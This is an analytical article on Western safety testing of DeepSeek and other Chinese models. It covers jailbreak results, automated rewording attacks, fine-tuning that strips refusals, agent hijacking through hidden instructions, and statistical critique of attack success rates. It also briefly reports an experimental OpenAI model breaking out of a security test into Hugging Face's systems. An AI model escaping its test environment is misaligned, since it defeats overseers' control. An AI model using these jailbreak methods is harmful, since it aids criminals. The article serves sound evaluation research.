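# Western Safety Criticism of DeepSeek and Other Chinese AI Developers

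## DeepSeek, its critics and the levers they lack

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. It develops large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and lets anyone download them. Since January 2025, Western security firms, academics, safety organisations, rival companies and governments have criticised DeepSeek, and later other Chinese developers, for releasing capable models with weak safeguards. Most of these critics have little power over the companies.

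Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in July 2023 as an offshoot of the fund's AI research and still runs the company. It has only about 400 employees. DeepSeek describes itself as a research team that explores artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities, and keeps to an open-source approach.

Chinese developers began this period from behind. In October 2022 the US government imposed export controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and a month later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that many Chinese laboratories at first built on Llama, a model that the American company Meta had made available for download. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers and so does better at mathematics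 and programming. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025), R1 competed with OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, across a range of benchmarks.

Specialists would have been interested in any model that matched o1. Investors were alarmed because DeepSeek had matched it efficiently, in a country that US chip rules were meant to slow, and was giving the model away. Within a week, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suffered what Stanford HAI calls the biggest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history.

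### The Chinese developers at the end of 2026

DeepSeek took no outside money until mid-2026. It then raised around 50 billion yuan, including around 20 billion from Liang himself, at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan ($59.2 billion), according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. A second round followed within months. By November the company was valued at about $91.7 billion, according to company registration records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. DeepSeek's current models are the V4 series, released from April 2026, and V4.1-Flash, released in September.

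Among the start-ups, Moonshot AI comes closest. Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor, co-founded it in early 2023. In July 2026 the company released Kimi K3, a downloadable model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot said that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were better overall at the time, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Kitson reported in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (2026) that investors valued the company at around $50 billion in October and that it was preparing to list in Hong Kong in early 2027.

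Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is already listed in Hong Kong, and it has lost most of its market value since June. Its value passed HK$1 trillion after it released GLM-5.2 that month, as Feng reported in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (2026); the model ranked second worldwide on one web programming leaderboard. On 27 November the shares stood at HK$350.40, the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 reported in *港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强 智谱、MINIMAX-W盘中均大涨超18%* (2026). The company's monthly exchange filing, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), lists about 487.6 million shares, so the company was worth roughly HK$171 billion, about a sixth of the June figure.

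Alibaba and Tencent are large internet groups with many businesses besides AI models. Alibaba's Qwen models predate R1's success, and developers around the world build on them. Tencent has its own model, Hunyuan, which Jack Clark of Anthropic described in late 2024 as "by some measures" world class. Tencent's affiliates were also among the largest contributors to DeepSeek's second round, which gave Tencent a stake in its competitor.

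Together these companies dominate the market for downloadable models. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall cites a Mozilla figure that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers reach many models through one account and shop around by price, so its ranking is a poor guide to the habits of ordinary consumers, most of whom use a chatbot's own app. The ranking still shows why the safeguards on these models concern people outside China.

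### One model, reached in three ways

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access to the model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their strongest models, or it can publish the file. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, outside the developer's control. (Such models are commonly called "open source", though developers usually keep the training data and code to themselves.) DeepSeek offers its models through a website, an app and an API, which connects them to other companies' software. It also publishes weights, mostly under the MIT licence, as *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes. The licence lets people modify the models and make money from them.

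If someone asks a DeepSeek model to write working ransomware, the safeguards against it depend on where the model is running.

In DeepSeek's own app, the request goes to DeepSeek's servers. Developers train models to refuse requests like this one, and that tendency is stored in the model's weights. DeepSeek can also add guardrails outside the model, which are filters and checks that examine the request before the model receives it and the answer before the user does. The company can also notice repeated attempts, close the account, or tighten a filter overnight.

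The request could instead go through an American host, a company that has downloaded the same weights, runs them on its own servers and sells access. The host's customer is often a deployer, a company that builds the model into its own product or operations, such as a coding assistant. DeepSeek never sees the request. The trained refusal remains because it is part of the weights, but DeepSeek's guardrails are absent, and any filtering is up to the host or the deployer.

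When a user runs the model on their own machine, no company stands in between, and the model's trained refusal is the only obstacle. The full-size models need a powerful server, but DeepSeek also published small versions of R1 that fit on a laptop. The easier way past the refusal is a jailbreak, a prompt or technique that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, for instance by presenting the ransom program as part of a novel. The user can keep trying in private, with nobody counting the failed attempts. A more thorough user can train the model a little further on examples of compliant answers until the refusals disappear. DeepSeek acknowledged in a risk policy of December 2026 that the guardrails on its service do not come with the weights, as 刘 reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026).

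Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with under attack. This rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which of the three settings the tester used. A test through the app measures the model and its filters together, while a test of downloaded weights measures the model alone. Likewise, if DeepSeek adds a filter to its app, the ransom request may fail there the next day, but every copy that people have already downloaded behaves as before, and DeepSeek cannot recall them.

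More refusals are not always an improvement, because a safeguard that stops an attacker may also stop the people responding to an attack. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hall recounts that Hugging Face's investigators first turned to commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so they used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, argues in the same article that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions a deployer gives it.

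### Who the critics are

Security firms were among the first to test R1. They test models by attacking them and sell protection against such attacks, so an alarming result is also good marketing. The result can still be correct, and others can check it if the firm publishes its method.

Academic testers have less to sell and tend to be more interested in comparing many developers by one standard. Some don't attack models at all. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, for example, examines what DeepSeek discloses in its published documents, including its privacy policy.

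AI safety organisations, mostly non-profits, worry most about catastrophic risk, meaning mass harm such as AI-aided biological or cyber attacks, or loss of human control over AI. European and recent Chinese documents call this systemic risk. These organisations worry less about models that insult people or repeat propaganda. They want developers to test for dangerous abilities before release and publish the results.

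Rival laboratories know the technology best but also have the clearest conflict of interest. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek had used thousands of fake accounts to hold millions of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, and had trained its own models on the answers. The accusation may well be right, but Anthropic would also gain if governments acted on it.

Governments acted early, mostly over concerns about data. According to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, by early 2025 Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had blocked or banned the app on government devices, and NASA and the US Navy had told employees not to use it. The US government also tests models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

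Some of these groups want DeepSeek to make its models safer, and others want the models off American and European computers altogether. A developer that expects a ban whatever it does has less reason to fix safety problems.

### Six levers

Criticism influences a company when a group the company depends on adopts it. A Western laboratory has at least six such groups: staff, customers, investors, the press, courts and legislators.

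Staff at Western laboratories have publicly resigned and signed open letters over safety, and an employer competing for scarce specialists has to take such protests seriously. Staff pressure is a weak lever at DeepSeek, which recruits largely from Chinese universities, often new graduates. Few of them are likely to have spent time in communities where Western safety arguments are common.

Business customers can make safety a condition of a contract. This gives them some influence over a Chinese developer, but they don't often use it because they are attracted by the low cost. *Many US tech firms are turning to China's DeepSeek* (Hale, 2026) describes American firms switching as the bills for American models rose. A company that runs downloaded weights pays DeepSeek nothing, so it has no payment to withhold. In November 2026 the Trump administration was considering whether to make US companies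 disclose their use of Chinese models, hoping that publicity would deter them, according to Reuters reporting summarised in 鉅亨網's *#DeepSeek 新聞*, a Taiwanese news feed.

Foreign critics have almost no way to reach DeepSeek through its investors. Liang still held about two thirds of the company after the second round, and the backers Yicai Global names are overwhelmingly Chinese, including the battery maker CATL and the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* reported that Moonshot had to unwind its overseas holding company after new Chinese rules. Hong Kong listings may reopen this channel a little, since foreigners can buy the shares and listed companies have to disclose their risks.

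The press can embarrass a Western laboratory into answering, but it has little power over DeepSeek. When the *South China Morning Post* reported that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of its most serious risks, DIGITIMES could not get a comment from the company. Experts cited by DIGITIMES think Chinese firms stay quiet about such work to avoid unsettling the market. American companies, by contrast, have an incentive to publish risk reports because the reports help them raise money.

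Courts can make an American laboratory hand over documents and pay damages. They have almost no such power over a developer whose staff and main assets are in China, where enforcing an American judgment is slow and uncertain. The MIT licence also disclaims all liability for what people do with the weights.

Legislators can require companies in their own country to publish safety plans and report incidents. American legislators can bar a Chinese developer from government contracts or cut off its supply of chips, but they can't order it to test a model before release. The European Union has somewhat more power over Chinese developers, because its rules apply to models that companies offer on its market.

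### Two possible answers

Because Western critics have so little direct leverage, it is uncertain whether their criticism changes what Chinese developers do or mainly gives Western policymakers arguments. If it does change practice, we would expect developers to fix the weaknesses critics reported fairly soon afterwards, and in the model weights as well as the app. The best evidence would be a developer citing the criticism as its reason for a fix. The criticism might also influence developers indirectly, through Chinese regulators and evaluators who share the concern, or through hosts and deployers who want a safer product.

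If the criticism mainly supplies arguments, the same test results should appear in congressional reports, bans on government use and the case for tighter export controls, while developers change little or change for reasons of their own. The results could also strengthen the race narrative, the claim that the US and China are competing for AI supremacy and that slowing down for safety means losing. A test meant to make one model safer could then weaken the case for caution everywhere else.

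A single test can have both effects, so the evidence has to show which is larger. Dates alone can't show this, because DeepSeek published its risk policy almost two years after R1. By then, Chinese regulators, new shareholders and its models' growing abilities could each have given it a reason to act.

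## The safety tests of DeepSeek R1 in early 2025 and how they were publicised

Outside testers published their first findings about R1's safeguards on 27 January 2025, a week after its release, when KELA, a company that monitors cybercrime, announced that it had jailbroken the model and obtained ransomware and instructions for making explosives and toxins. Meyer (2025) reported in *China's DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation* that one of the jailbreaks used an old weakness that OpenAI had already fixed in its recent models. KELA called R1 "significantly more vulnerable" than ChatGPT, but Meyer describes only individual examples as evidence.

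Examples can prove that a model has a weakness, and *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), accepts this as a legitimate use of attack testing. But to show that one model is more vulnerable than another, a tester needs rates that measure the same thing for both.

Two days after KELA, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, reported that DeepSeek's chatbot gave a false answer or no answer to 83% of NewsGuard's questions about the news. This put it tenth out of eleven chatbots, and the other ten were Western. NewsGuard normally keeps its ranking anonymous and names a chatbot only when it first joins the comparison, so it named DeepSeek but not the Western chatbot that came last.

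### The Cisco and University of Pennsylvania test

Cisco published the best-known test on 31 January 2025, in a blog post by researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought in 2024.

The researchers took their requests from HarmBench, a public collection that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced so that others could compare attacks and defences on the same material. It has 400 text requests in seven categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities and general harm. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then wrote requests that break the law or widely held norms. The standard is American in origin, although a request for help with malware would be unacceptable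 in China too.

Cisco's team drew 50 of these requests at random. In a paper dated four days later, *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, the same team (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reported sampling from HarmBench's 200 "standard" requests. Those exclude copyright, which would explain why Cisco counted only six categories of harm.

The team reworded the requests with an automated attack, in which language models rewrite a request, estimate how close each version comes to getting an answer, and try again. The paper's usual settings produce 240 versions of each request. For this test, the team developed the versions on other models and then sent them to R1.

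Cisco defined its attack success rate as the share of requests "for which jailbreaks were found", so a request counted as a success if any version of it worked. R1 could have refused most versions of every request and still scored 100%.

All the models ran at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. At 0 the model always picks the most likely next word, so another team that repeats the test should get much the same answers. The setting also prevents one way of inflating the score, because at higher temperatures an attacker can repeat the same request until the model happens to comply.

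The team used software that detects refusals to decide whether a model had complied, and people then checked the jailbreaks. These checks make it unlikely that many refusals were counted as successful jailbreaks, but they do not show that the instructions R1 gave would have worked. The assessment cost less than $50.

R1 complied with all 50 requests. In the table, the score for o1-preview (an early version of OpenAI's o1) comes from Cisco, and the other American models' scores come from Sabbaghi and colleagues' paper. The intervals and p-values are calculated from the counts using exact methods. A p-value is the probability that two equally vulnerable models would differ by at least this much by chance alone.

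| Model (developer) | Successes out of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% interval | p-value against R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 50 | 100% | 93–100% | |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 48 | 96% | 86–99.5% | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 43 | 86% | 73–94% | 0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 32 | 64% | 49–77% | below 0.001 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 18 | 36% | 23–51% | below 0.001 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 13 | 26% | 15–40% | below 0.001 |

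### What 50 requests can show

The 100% attack success rate against R1 came from only 50 requests, so it is uncertain. The textbook margin of error does not reflect this uncertainty because it multiplies the success rate by the failure rate, and a failure rate of zero gives a margin of zero. Bowyer and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025), a paper on the statistics of language-model tests, that researchers should use exact or Bayesian methods instead of this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

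If the attack would succeed on a share *q* of all requests of this kind, the probability of 50 successes in a row is *q*⁵⁰. That probability is about one in twenty if *q* is 94%, and about one in forty if *q* is 93%. The exact method therefore gives a lower bound for R1 of about 94% or 93%, depending on which of these probabilities is used as the cutoff. The true rate was very probably at least that high.

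The attack succeeded in all 50 trials against R1 and in 48 of 50 against Llama. If the two models were equally vulnerable and the two failures fell at random, both would be against Llama about a quarter of the time (50/100 × 49/99), and both would be against R1 equally often. A gap at least this large would therefore occur by chance about half the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.49). A test that pairs the models' results request by request gives p = 0.5.

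Chance can't explain the gap between R1 and o1-preview. The attack failed on 37 of o1-preview's 50 requests, and if the two models were equally vulnerable, a gap that large would appear in far fewer than one in a million tests. The comparison with GPT-4o is borderline. Its p-value of 0.01 is some evidence that R1 was more vulnerable, but the evidence is weaker because the table compares R1 with five models.

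The Cisco test shows that R1 was much easier to jailbreak than o1-preview or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not that it was easier to jailbreak than Llama.

It also doesn't show that the two were equally safe. The attack was so strong that success rates were near the maximum, which left little room for a difference to show. When Sabbaghi and colleagues sent only one version of each request, the success rate was between 34% and 56% against Llama and between 28% and 42% against GPT-4o. A weaker attack like this might have shown a difference between R1 and Llama, but the team had no time to run its other attacks on R1. We don't know whether R1 typically complied with the first version or the two-hundredth, which makes a large difference for an ordinary user who would try only a few.

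Chouldechova and colleagues show how quickly repeated attempts raise a score. If a request has a 1% chance of working each time, an attacker who tries it 392 times has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. In one experiment, they re-sent unaltered requests to an old Llama model up to 50 times each at a high temperature, and got an answer to 83% of them. A score that counts any success among many attempts therefore measures the attacker's persistence as well as the model's weakness. Such scores are acceptable if every model faces the same number of attempts, but comparing them with scores from a test that allowed a single try is misleading.

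The figure for o1-preview was also less reliable than it looked. Cisco's post gave 26%, while the team's own paper gave 56%, presumably because the researchers used a stronger variant of the attack. R1 still did clearly worse than 56%, but the two results for o1-preview are 30 points apart, about twice the gap between R1 and GPT-4o.

The results may also reflect safeguards outside the models themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic ran o1-preview and Claude on their own servers and could add guardrails, and Sabbaghi and colleagues describe both models as having stricter moderation. They tested Llama without Llama Guard, a separate filter that Meta supplies. Cisco did not say where R1 was running. The gap between R1 and o1-preview may therefore combine weaker trained refusals with missing filters. That combined effect is relevant to a company choosing between two chatbot services, but a company that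 wanted to download a model's weights could not have chosen o1-preview. Its main alternative was Llama, and the test gave little reason to think Llama was safer than R1.

Cisco went beyond its data when it suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". A test of finished models can't identify the cause of a weakness, and Llama, which Meta had trained using more conventional and expensive methods, did about as badly. Cisco also recommended that businesses use third-party guardrails, and its post mentioned AI Defense, a product of this kind that it sells.

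### "Failed every single test"

Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly" with those of other leading models, which had shown "at least partial resistance". Llama had resisted only two requests. Its score appeared in a chart in the same post, and one of the first readers to comment pointed out that Llama and GPT-4o did not do much better than R1.

Most journalists followed Cisco's summary. In *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*, published in Fortune, Dyos (2025) wrote that R1 "failed every single test" and mentioned only o1-preview's 26% for comparison. Capacity Media reported that DeepSeek had "failed all safety tests". Tangermann's article in Futurism was headlined *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*, and Tangermann wrote near the end that Llama had "flunked almost as badly". Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an 'F' in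 Safety From Researchers* mentioned in passing Llama's 96%, which would also have earned an F by the same standard.

The trade press covered the tests somewhat better. SecurityWeek chose a neutral headline, *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*, and listed all six models. But it gave four of the scores only as a range from 36% to 96%, so readers couldn't tell which model had scored 96%. CX Today, a site about customer service technology, ran a hostile headline but reported in the article that R1 was not considerably worse than Llama and GPT-4o.

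Several reports also described the test itself incorrectly. The researchers had 50 harmful requests and tried many versions of each, but SecurityWeek wrote that all of the jailbreak attempts had succeeded, and Gizmodo described 50 separate attacks. It is easy to confuse requests with attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the term "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks, whereas testers usually report the share of harmful goals that an attacker eventually reached. Dyos called the 50 requests "common" jailbreak prompts, but only the list of requests was common, and the attack was new. Wccftech credited the 50 tests to Adversa AI, another security company, which had jailbroken R1 separately.

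These headlines were accurate, except perhaps for the word "every", but they left out the comparison with other models. The two models at the top of the table were the two open-weight ones, one Chinese and one American. The headlines would have made readers worry about China, while the full table might have made them worry about open-weight models in general, or about GPT-4o, a closed model that also failed on 43 of 50 requests.

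### Two comparisons with o3-mini

Two academic studies soon compared R1 with o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released at the end of January. The broader one was *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025). Cisco partly funded it and employed two of its eight authors.

Zhou and colleagues tested five models: R1, o3-mini, Meta's Llama 3.3, DeepSeek's V3 (which does not write out its reasoning), and R1-70b, one of the smaller models that DeepSeek published alongside R1. DeepSeek made R1-70b by distillation, in this case by training Llama 3.3 further on answers that R1 had generated.

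Four of their tests used harmful requests without a jailbreak. The largest, AirBench, has 5,694 requests based on government regulations and company policies. The other three covered cyberattacks (377 requests), misuse of a tool that runs code (500) and phishing (200), in which the model tries to trick a simulated victim over several messages. A fifth test gave each model 810 ready-made jailbreak prompts. GPT-4o judged most of the answers. Higher figures are better in the first four rows of the table, and lower figures are better in the last row.

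| Test | R1 | R1-70b | V3 | Llama 3.3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests: safe answers | 51.6% | 46.0% | 38.8% | 52.9% | 70.1% |
| Cyberattacks: safe answers | 7.4% | 22.3% | 14.6% | 27.1% | 80.9% |
| Misuse of code tool: safe answers | 49.6% | 43.2% | 82.2% | 70.4% | 95.4% |
| Phishing: safe conversations | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 95.0% |
| Jailbreaks: attack success rate | 73.9% | 74.6% | 84.6% | 82.1% | 56.6% |

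R1 performed far worse than o3-mini throughout, and the gap was widest on requests about cybercrime. It did as well as Llama on general requests and worse on the cyber tests, but it resisted the jailbreaks better than any other open-weight model in the study. Zhou and colleagues found that R1 sometimes identified a disguised request in its reasoning and then gave a relatively safe answer.

These results also bear on Cisco's suspicion about cheap training. R1-70b gave fewer safe answers than Llama 3.3 on all four tests without jailbreaks, so DeepSeek's additional training seems to have weakened the refusals Meta had built in. Compared with V3, R1 was safer on general requests but much less safe with the code tool. Zhou and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek did too little safety training on R1, which is a simpler explanation than a flaw in how it learned to reason.

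The researchers did find a problem peculiar to reasoning models. R1 shows users its reasoning, which was less safe than its final answers on all four tests that compared the two. In one example, the model listed ways of breaking into a computer network, noted that this was illegal, and refused, but the user had already seen the suggestions. KELA had raised the same concern in January. When R1 did comply, its answers also tended to be more detailed and more useful to a criminal than V3's.

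Part of o3-mini's advantage came with more refusals of harmless questions. It refused 7.2% of a set of harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous, compared with 3.2% for R1. That 4-point difference is small next to the gap of more than 70 points on cyberattacks.

In a second, narrower study, *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) sent 1,260 harmful requests to o3-mini and R1-70b. They used R1-70b instead of the full R1 because their computers could not run the full model. They balanced the requests across 14 subjects, six writing styles and five kinds of persuasion. R1-70b gave 151 unsafe answers (12%) and o3-mini gave 15 (1.2%). The team had early access to o3-mini through OpenAI's safety testing programme.

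The distinction between a model and its service matters when interpreting this tenfold gap. OpenAI's filter rejected 565 of the 1,260 requests (44.8%), apparently before o3-mini received them, and the researchers counted every rejection as a safe answer. They ran R1-70b on their own server with no filter. They acknowledged that they had in effect tested OpenAI's whole system.

The researchers' earlier results allow a fairer comparison, because they had sent the same requests to older OpenAI models when this filter was not in place. Before any human checking, their automatic judge marked 161 of R1-70b's answers as unsafe, 79 of GPT-4o's and 59 of GPT-4's. By that measure, R1-70b gave about twice as many unsafe answers as GPT-4o, a much smaller gap than the tenfold one with o3-mini. GPT-3.5, by then an old model, did worse than R1-70b. Some of the tenfold gap probably came from the filter and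 some from o3-mini's better training, but the study can't separate the two.

The security company Enkrypt AI concluded that R1 was 11 times more likely than o1 to produce harmful output, according to BGR. AppSOC, another security company, ran 6,400 tests on a version of R1 and found high failure rates, ITPro Today reported on 12 February. The Wall Street Journal ran its own tests with safety experts and, according to Tech Monitor, found R1 significantly easier to jailbreak than models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Cisco, the two academic teams, Enkrypt AI and the Journal had different interests and methods, so their shared finding that R1, or its smaller version R1-70b, was weaker on safety than leading closed American models is better evidence than any individual score.

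The scores differ widely, even for a single model. Without a jailbreak, R1-70b gave unsafe answers to 54% of harmful requests in Zhou and colleagues' largest test and 12% in Arrieta and colleagues'. In a third test, by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, R1-70b refused almost all such requests.

Safety test results depend largely on what testers count as harmful. Zhou and colleagues counted an answer as safe only if nothing in it helped with the request. FAR.AI scores whether the model refused and, if it complied, how specific and convincing its help was. Tests also use different requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a widely used set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps.

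Errors by the judging model can also create differences in scores. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each comply with half of all requests but score 46% and 60%, because the judge is right about 80% of the time on each but makes different kinds of mistakes. The researchers advise testers to publish the judge's error rate for every model they compare.

### When fine-tuning removes the safeguards

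FAR.AI was mainly interested in how easily someone could remove a model's refusals altogether. On 3 February, three days after Cisco's post, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) published their first results in *Illusory Safety*. They used fine-tuning, a brief period of further training on new examples, which can remove the refusals from downloaded weights. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also sold fine-tuning as a service for some of their closed models, with safety measures such as restrictions on the examples a customer could use.

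Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned R1-70b, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku to comply with harmful requests. Before the fine-tuning, all four refused nearly all such requests, and the highest harmfulness score was Gemini's 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80% and rarely refused. The American companies' restrictions did not prevent this, although the researchers thought a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped this particular attack.

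They also tried about a dozen jailbreaks on the unmodified models, this time including the full R1. R1 was "somewhat less robust" than the others, though the difference varied greatly between jailbreaks. It was especially large for non-violent crimes such as fraud and cybercrime. Zhou and colleagues had found R1 weakest on phishing and cyberattacks, and Arrieta and colleagues had found R1-70b weakest on financial crime and theft, so this seems to have been a real gap in DeepSeek's safety training.

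In early 2025, how R1's safety compared with that of American models depended on how much effort the user made. Someone who just asked for help with a crime was more likely to get it from R1 than from o3-mini. A persistent attacker with an automated tool could get almost anything out of R1 or Llama and most things out of GPT-4o, but would have had a harder time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-preview. An attacker who could fine-tune a model would have found little difference between DeepSeek and the American models that Murphy and colleagues tested.

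OpenAI had remedies that DeepSeek lacked. It could add the missing filter, inspect customers' training examples more strictly or stop selling fine-tuning, and each of these steps would protect everyone from then on. DeepSeek could do nothing similar for weights that people had already downloaded. This is a good argument for caution about publishing the weights of very capable models, and it applies to Meta as much as to DeepSeek. Murphy and colleagues concluded that both kinds of developer should assess any model that users can fine-tune as if its refusals did not exist, and ask how much harm its abilities could do. By that standard, the difference between 96% and 100% on HarmBench matters little.

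DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Fortune asked about the Cisco test. According to SecurityWeek, it did fix a smaller problem at about the same time, after researchers told the company that they had got R1 to disclose its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a service gives its model. Strengthening R1's refusals would have required new training and a new release. All the scores above describe models from early 2025, which their developers have since replaced. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in 2026, still found attack success rates of 98% to 100%, and a public jailbreak for the previous model worked on it unchanged.

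## How government testers and safety scorecards have graded Chinese developers

On 30 September 2025, the US government's CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI also assesses international competition in AI under the plan, so it was examining DeepSeek as a rival as well as a source of risk. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof of American dominance.

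CAISI used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, 13 of which measured performance in areas such as software engineering. Some of the 19 were public. CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies and kept them private, which prevented developers from training a model on the answers but also kept outsiders from checking the questions.

DeepSeek trailed American models by more on security than on performance. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best, V3.1. CAISI described R1-0528 as the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but when CAISI used a common jailbreak, it complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

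CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools, for instance by reading and answering a user's email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an incoming message, and so harm a user who has asked for nothing harmful. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

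The figure of 12 is a ratio, and a deployer also needs the underlying rates. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported one pair of rates, with R1 trying to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests and the American models in 4%. A 4% rate is also unsafe if an attacker can keep trying. In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and CAISI reported at least one success against every model.

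### Bare weights against finished services

CAISI probably compared DeepSeek's bare weights with American services that had guardrails. Ticong wrote that CAISI ran the models from local weights instead of using their developers' APIs. That can't be true of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish those weights. CAISI almost certainly reached these three models through a service.

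CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a later test of another Chinese model, describes a setup of this kind. CAISI ran the Chinese weights on its own servers with no added filters and queried the American models through cloud services. It left the American companies' filters on for the security tests. It warned that the Chinese developers' own APIs might give different results, especially on security.

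The arrangement is realistic for a company choosing between a free download and a paid American service. It is less useful for judging whether DeepSeek trains its models less carefully than OpenAI does. In Arrieta and colleagues' study, OpenAI's filter alone rejected 45% of the requests.

Even so, filters are unlikely to explain most of a gap between 94% and 8%. One of the four American models, gpt-oss, is open-weight, so CAISI could run it in the same way as DeepSeek's. If the 8% is a plain average of all four, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, and it reached 32% only if the other three refused everything. Ticong's range for the American models, 5% to 12%, suggests a much lower figure. (Ticong's range for DeepSeek, 95% to 100%, doesn't quite fit CAISI's own 94%, so these numbers are approximate.)

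This argument fails if CAISI left gpt-oss out of the jailbreak test. It also doesn't extend to hijacking, because CAISI compared DeepSeek there with American "frontier" models, which may not include gpt-oss.

### Two tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's next evaluation of DeepSeek, published on 1 May 2026, covered only V4 Pro's capability and cost, not jailbreaks or hijacking (CAISI, 2026). Its December 2025 report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had also left out both.

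CAISI measured V4 Pro's capability with item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then puts the models on a scale where each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task.

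V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has about 12 times the odds of solving a given task, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek had reported that V4 Pro matched American models only two months old. CAISI's results differ from DeepSeek's largely because of the benchmarks each chose. On GPQA, a well-known public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which makes its estimate more credible than one based on benchmarks DeepSeek selected.

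DeepSeek had meanwhile overcome CAISI's earlier criticism about cost. In September 2025, CAISI had found an American model that performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less to use. By May 2026, V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. DeepSeek had a strong reason to lower its prices regardless of CAISI's criticism, because customers notice price immediately.

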